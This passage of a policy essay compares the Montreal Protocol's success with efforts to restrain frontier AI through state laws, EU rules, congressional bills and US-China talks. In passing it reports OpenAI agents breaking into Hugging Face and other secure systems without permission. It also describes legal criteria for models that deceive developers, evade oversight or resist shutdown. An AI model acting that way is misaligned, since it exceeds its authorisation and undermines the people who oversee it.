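A 50 per cent cut would not have been enough to save the ozone layer, but the treaty made it easy to go further. Members meet every year and receive regular assessments from panels of scientists and engineers. If they cannot agree unanimously to tighten the cuts on a chemical the treaty already covers, a large majority can do so, and the new limit binds everyone without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes longer because each country has to ratify the change. In London in 1990, members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen two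 years later they moved the date forward to 1996.

Poorer countries that used few CFCs had ten more years to make each cut. Many still hesitated, since richer countries consumed more than 80 per cent of all CFCs and had caused most of the damage. China and India, which expected to sell hundreds of millions of refrigerators, stayed out at first. In 1990 the richer countries therefore agreed to set up a fund to pay for the switch away from CFCs. It began with $160 million for three years and would grow by $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

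The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members could not buy CFCs from them, later could not sell CFCs to them, and eventually could not buy their refrigerators, air conditioners or other products that contained the chemicals.

### Why joining was better than staying out

The two-company game shows what the trade limits did if the players are instead two countries, which choose between joining the treaty (pacing) and staying out (racing). If staying out while the other country joins earns 5, because the outsider can take over the market its rival has given up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and neither country joins.

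Now suppose that trade limits reduce an outsider's payoff by 2, but only if the other country is a member, because two outsiders can still trade freely with each other.

| One country's payoff | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| It joins | 4 | 0 |
| It stays out, without trade limits | 5 | 2 |
| It stays out, with trade limits | 3 | 2 |

The trade limits turn the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, in which each side must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. If an outsider loses t from the trade limits, the required probability is 2/(1 + t), so raising t to 3 would reduce it to one-half. With many countries, each new member closes another market to outsiders, which increases t and makes the next country more willing to join. The economist Scott Barrett makes a similar argument in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

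A stag hunt can still fail if everyone waits for someone else to go first. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. A government could ratify early without the risk of cutting production alone and getting a payoff of 0.

It is hard to prove how many countries joined because of trade. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992, before the limits on products took full effect. But countries could also join for their reputation or, if they were poor enough, for money from the fund. The limits were at least credible, because the countries that imposed them controlled most of the world's markets.

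### DuPont changes sides

DuPont could lose its CFC business without much harm. In 1985 it had half the American market for CFCs and 27 per cent of the world market, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales, according to Smith. The American aerosol ban had left the industry with too many factories, and prices had barely kept up with inflation for over a decade.

DuPont had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. The substitutes would cost 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless CFCs were banned. At one point DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand with one group of substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. If it sold 40 per cent of the old volume at five times the old price, its revenue would double. Customers would not object much,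 because the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to study how growing production of the chemicals would affect the ozone layer. Almost every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss. That September DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit. Its executives thought strict American rules were otherwise inevitable, and after the aerosol ban they did not want to face restrictions again that their European rivals escaped. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that it would give those rivals no advantage.

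The company still resisted a complete phase-out. In early 1988 American senators asked it to stop making CFCs, and it answered that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. In March an international panel reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. Within days DuPont said it would phase out CFCs entirely.

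DuPont has attributed its decision to science rather than profit. It told Congress in 2007 that it had acted voluntarily and on the scientific consensus, and a DuPont manager testified in 1990 that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing supports this account, since the company reversed its position immediately after the panel's report.

But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, so managers hardly needed to discuss money again two years later. Smith points out that the company spent relatively little on research into substitutes until the treaty guaranteed a market for them. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, twenty years after promising to stop if they proved dangerous. It replied that customers needed CFCs for existing equipment and that the US government had asked it to continue.

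DuPont seems to have wanted a treaty mainly for profit, and to have accepted a full phase-out when it did mainly because of the science. Neither profit nor science would have been enough without the threat of regulation. DuPont's change of position helped the ozone layer, but it is weak evidence of conscience by the test of sincerity that applies to Anthropic's delays, because the company stood to profit from it.

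Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance a coalition of "the green and the greedy". They advise environmentalists to look for companies that would gain from a rule their competitors oppose. Such a company will also try to shape the rule, but DuPont did not keep control of this one. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, with an eventual ban on the most widely used one. DuPont had hoped to sell a new solvent to electronics manufacturers, but they found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them.

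### Results

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-destroying substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the old chemicals are still in the air. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment's estimates that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. The full version of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due at the end of the year, may revise these dates.

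One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, mainly because an unusually strong ring of cold winds kept the air over Antarctica isolated. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000.

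The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that little would escape and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent of the chemicals leak out, compared with the 0.5 per cent previously assumed. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Some of the substitutes for the phased-out chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut those too.

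### How scientists traced a secret source

CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, stays in the air for about fifty years, so scientists can predict how fast it should disappear once production ends. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in its concentration had slowed by about half since 2012. Emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The gas was becoming relatively more concentrated in the northern hemisphere, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

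The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and eighteen companies admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models and traced about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

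So members caught a serious breach without inspecting factories, though it took about six years. Measurements from the monitoring stations could account for only around half of the increase, partly because large regions have no stations nearby. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members discussed adding stations at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali but could not agree on the arrangements. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade, but they promised the fund $695 million for 2027–2029, just under half of it left over from earlier years.

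### How AI differs from CFCs

The AI industry most resembles the CFC industry in having few major producers. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the CFC business, and only a handful build frontier models, using chips from an even more concentrated supply chain. Rules can therefore start with a few firms. Some heads of AI companies now ask for common rules, much as DuPont did. A developer with better safety methods than its rivals could profit from a law that required those methods.

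Substitutes are much harder to find for advanced AI. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold, but a frontier developer's customers pay for the capability itself, so a weaker model will not satisfy them in the same way. DuPont also had far less to lose from a phase-out than a frontier developer would have.

AI also has no equivalent of the ozone measurements, which gave governments one number to watch and later exposed the cheating in China. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, which can give campaigners for AI restraint some encouragement. Governments acted on a measured loss and a plausible explanation. An AI agreement would therefore not necessarily need proof of a coming catastrophe, but it might need a warning sign that rival governments could check for themselves.

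The hardest difference to overcome is that many officials expect AI to make their country more powerful than its rivals, whereas no government expected that of CFCs. This makes trade limits less effective. If a country gained 10 instead of 5 by staying out while the other joined, the limits would have to take away more than 6 before joining became worthwhile. A country that expected AI to give it lasting military superiority might accept almost any loss of trade.

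## Laws and regulators that try to bind AI developers

The Montreal Protocol worked because governments turned its limits into laws that CFC producers had to obey. In early December 2026, AI developers faced much looser laws. Congress had not passed any safety law for frontier developers. California's law on frontier models was in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that would start on 1 January 2027, but these state laws mostly require transparency. The European Commission has had a stronger power since August, when it became able to make a company take a model off the European market.

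### California's two attempts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

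Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million if that computing cost $1 billion.

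Newsom had criticised the focus on large models, yet SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the ban on dangerous releases. The ban was evidently harder for him or the industry to accept than the threshold.

### What New York's bill lost

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The version legislators approved in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

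Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. They did, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended shows how much had changed:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
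|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | Developers may not deploy them | Developers must publish how they assess and reduce the risk |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | The attorney general can seek them | The section on violations provides only for fines |
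| Use inside the company | Counts as deployment, with exceptions such as testing | Developers must follow their own published plan for managing the risk and send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months |

The change to the rules on internal use may have mattered most for the race. The June version exempted work on developing "the frontier model", which arguably meant only the model in question. A company that used one dangerous model to build the next might therefore have broken the law. The final version does not forbid this, but it requires the company to publish and follow its own plan for managing the risks of internal use, and to send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

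The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The June version included any critical failure of a company's controls, and any case of a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. Under the final version, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. These conditions would give a company many grounds to argue that it need not report such a break-in.

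Several groups wanted the bill weakened or stopped. The AI Alliance, an association whose members include Meta and IBM, told legislators the bill was unworkable. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the bill. Hochul said she wanted to match California, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* attributes the revenue threshold to her negotiations. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, claimed in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that supporters had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". That may be true, but the industry did not need to defeat the bill once the ban was gone.

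Bores could also point to some gains. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California. It has a new office, DIGIT, to carry out the law, which large developers must fund. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul has also considered requiring an emergency off switch for advanced models.

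### Can a disclosure law slow anyone down?

A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers who owns the company and whom to contact, so although the requirement resembles a licence, a company could file truthfully without knowing whether its model was safe.

A more promising provision of the law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and lets the attorney general fine them if they do not. If Anthropic's framework still contained its 2023 promise to pause, breaking that promise after 1 January could be illegal. But a company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

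The fines are too small to change the payoffs of a race. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half hour, and would earn the original $30 million fine in about five hours. A court order delaying a release for three months would have cost far more, so losing the power to seek such orders probably mattered more than the cut in fines.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California law but also requires annual independent audits of whether companies comply. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, which a regulator who only reads the company's reports might miss. But frontier developers release new models every few months, so a company may have replaced the model involved in a violation before the annual audit. Auditors also have to pass a company that follows its framework, even if the framework is weak.

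All these states define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and better algorithms keep weakening that test. Legislators introduced the RAISE bill in March 2025, 21 months before it takes effect. At the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability would fall over that period from 10^26 to about a seventh of that. The leading companies will remain covered because they keep using more computing power, but a company behind them could build a model as dangerous as the ones legislators had in mind without reaching the threshold.

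### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose large-scale risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, could pose such risks. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

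The Commission would normally begin a case by requesting information, and it can fine a company for giving a false or incomplete answer. It can then test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's highest fine.

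These powers could delay a release, and a company that expects a delay may spend longer on safety beforehand. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market. A developer could keep a new model inside its American laboratories, use it to build a better one and offer Europeans an older product. The Commission could do little about that, and European customers would have less capable AI while the race continued elsewhere.

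Europe also worries about falling behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. The EU later adopted amendments, known as the Omnibus, that postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Omnibus left the Commission's powers over frontier models in place, so the delays gave more time to the users of AI than to its leading developers.

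### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the signatories promised measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

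Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in Townhall that the accord "beats years of rulemaking" by slow agencies. He has a point about speed, since the signing came only 17 days after Amodei called for outside evaluators. A public ceremony with most of the main competitors could also create common knowledge. But the promises concern audits, so each company learns that its rivals will let auditors in, but not that any of them will slow down.

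Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he considers essential to global competition and the American stock market, according to AP. An early draft of his 2 June executive order would have given the government access to some frontier models for up to 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days and does not authorise compulsory licences, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Under this arrangement, intelligence agencies can examine models only if developers agree.

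The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has legal power over AI companies. In September 2026 an official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand internal documents and sue companies that mislead their customers, which might make developers more careful about what they claim for their safety measures. It has no general authority to decide how fast they build AI.

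### The effort to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried harder to restrain state legislators than to restrain AI developers. After the Senate refused to block state AI laws in July 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department that December to set up a task force to challenge them in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also became ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws. None of these measures was an act of Congress, and no court had endorsed the FTC's theory.

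Pressure can weaken or block state AI laws without a court ruling, though. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader the bill was "unfixable", and that it died there after passing a House committee without dissent. Republican voters apparently did not hold the bill against Fiefia, who won a June primary for a state Senate seat with 69.5 per cent of the vote against the sitting senator. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

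The industry has also lobbied state by state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The group estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions.

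Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, also argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable complaint about age verification laws, which many websites must follow, but a weak one about the frontier laws. A small company is unlikely to train a model using 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue.

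A single federal rule would be better than fifty state rules if it were at least as strict as the best of them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws on developing frontier models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states objected. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later. If Congress blocked state laws and then failed to update its own, states could not fill the gap until the three years were over.

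### Bills that could stop a model

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the chance to legislate before the midterms was essentially gone. A group of senators was still negotiating a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were doing so (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

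Several other bills would go beyond disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones:

| Bill | What it would stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a model, by order of the commerce secretary | If there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A running system, by order of the homeland security secretary | After certain catastrophic incidents |
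| Human Control Over AI Act | Models capable of recursive self-improvement | Until federal safeguards exist |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release of superintelligence, and advanced AI development | The ban has no end date, and the pause lasts until a federal agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act had the best prospects because it began with support from both parties. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, after taking it out of their larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require incident reports and independent audits. Its emergency power would extend to unreleased models, where much of the race takes place.

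But the word "imminent" makes that power hard to use. Suppose an auditor finds that a company has no reliable way to contain its next model, which is six months from completion. The danger is serious but not imminent, so the secretary would probably have to wait. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix such gaps earlier.

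The proposed ban on superintelligence has a different problem in its definition. The criteria include a model's ability to speed up AI research, to enter secure systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents have already entered secure systems without permission. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer might escape the ban by keeping a reliable off switch.

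Some Republicans prefer to start with reporting requirements. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has proposed that developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. These would include any attempt by a model to evade human oversight, whether or not it hurts anyone, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. His bill is stricter than New York's law on that point.

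### The votes a law would need

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member votes, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump.

These numbers make it risky to strengthen a bill. In November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in force and require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. The new version would do more to restrain the race, but it might lose the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

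Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. Doing so might win Trump's signature, but the priorities Daniels lists from the framework are child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, free speech and AI education. A law limited to those subjects could do some good without affecting how quickly anyone trains a frontier model.

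Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a special committee on AI, while incoming heads of existing House committees have lobbied against a similar idea because they would lose influence. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Hickenlooper said of Congress in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, three years after Democrats set up an AI working group. On 4 December AP found no clear agreement on which proposals could become law. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, but those limits target developers in China.

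### Can regulators lead?

Unlike a pope, a scientist or a chief executive, legislators can bind a company that disagrees with them, and voters can remove them if they use that power badly. A law can also apply to every competitor at once, which is why Amodei still asks for one.

Laws are slow, however. The RAISE Act will have taken 21 months from introduction to enforcement, and Congress has taken longer and achieved less. Legislators can avoid some of this delay by giving an agency standing powers. The European Commission does not need a new law each time a developer announces a model, and under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could suspend one without waiting for Congress. But voters have less control over an official's decision than over a statute, and a secretary who shared Trump's views might never issue an order.

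An agency with such powers would also need people who understand the models. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Congress has never formally authorised the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI systems. The larger draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised it and given it $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic is reportedly paying Accenture twice that much a year on average to evaluate Anthropic alone.

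## An agreement between the United States and China

An American law would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the Chinese companies that build advanced models. Opponents of restraint therefore argue that if American companies slowed down, China would take the lead and an authoritarian government would control the most powerful AI. This is the hardest argument for supporters of a slowdown to answer. Its strength depends on how quickly China could catch up and whether the Chinese government would agree to slow down too.

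### How far behind China is

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch's figures exclude models that companies in either country have not released.

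On these estimates, the United States would probably lose its lead if it halted development for a year while Chinese companies kept up their present pace. They might slow down, though, because they learn a good deal from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on answers from Claude. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have to make more of the next advances themselves, and nobody knows how much that would slow them.

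China also has far fewer advanced chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample and China about 15 per cent. American export controls, which began in 2022, are one reason. The best American chip Chinese companies may buy is the H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced, and they have ordered few. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's policy, but Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls also suggest that they need foreign chips.

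One way around US export controls on chips was to rent computing power abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Another way is smuggling. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that he believes it is happening. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* says the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips.

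This shift could make a later agreement harder to verify. A handful of factories now produce virtually all high-end AI chips, which is why Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. If export controls push China into building a separate industry, foreign inspectors will have to track a second supply chain in a country that has reason to hide it. Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them. The controls may still be worth having, but a government that wants both a lead in AI and an agreement has to weigh the two goals against each other.

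### What China's leaders and scientists say

China already has binding AI rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules exempt systems not offered to the public, so a Chinese developer can use an unreleased model to help build a better one, as an American developer can. Gulf News reports that Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking.

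Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that needs good brakes before it can safely speed up. A Chinese standards committee's 2024 safety framework lists the possibility that AI could compete with humans for control. When President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

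Some Chinese scientists have been more specific. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, joined Bengio and others in a statement from Beijing that proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. American campaigners asked for something close to this two years later in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

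None of these statements includes a promise to slow down, and since 2017 China's official plan has been to lead the world in AI by 2030. Trump is just as ambiguous. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two countries could work on safeguards together, but he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). SI stands for super intelligence, his preferred name for AI.

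If both leaders think the winner gets everything, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance will not help. If each is more afraid of losing control of AI than of coming second, they may be in a stag hunt. Their public statements are consistent with either.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Both men oversee economic policy, so the talks began as part of the trade negotiations.

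After Xi visited Washington later that month, each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents", with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The American name does not mean the talks are limited to machines more intelligent than people.

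The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

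The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Such a channel could be valuable even without any limits on AI. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would also be of little use unless each country admitted its own failures.

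Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, and he called this a major achievement of the trip. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions no specific military limits. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the whole operation. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

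The dialogue was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so it is uncertain whether the meeting took place. In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would at least concern the companies' conduct. Trump and Xi may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December.

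### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and campaigners, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

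The panel can describe policies but not prescribe them, and its mandate excludes military AI. It cannot inspect a data centre or demand a company's test results. The United States also voted against the panel's proposed members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. American officials may therefore dismiss its reports.

The panel could still help, as the scientific assessments did under the Montreal Protocol. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept each other's warnings about a model, but they might both accept a finding by scientists from many countries. Such a finding would mainly help by making the danger common knowledge between the two governments, but neither would learn from it what the other was training.

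### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would go much further, stopping progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other members.

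The main limit is on the total number of computing operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The draft agreement's upper limit on training computation is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and a tenth of that in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek-R1, which made the company famous in early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would permit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

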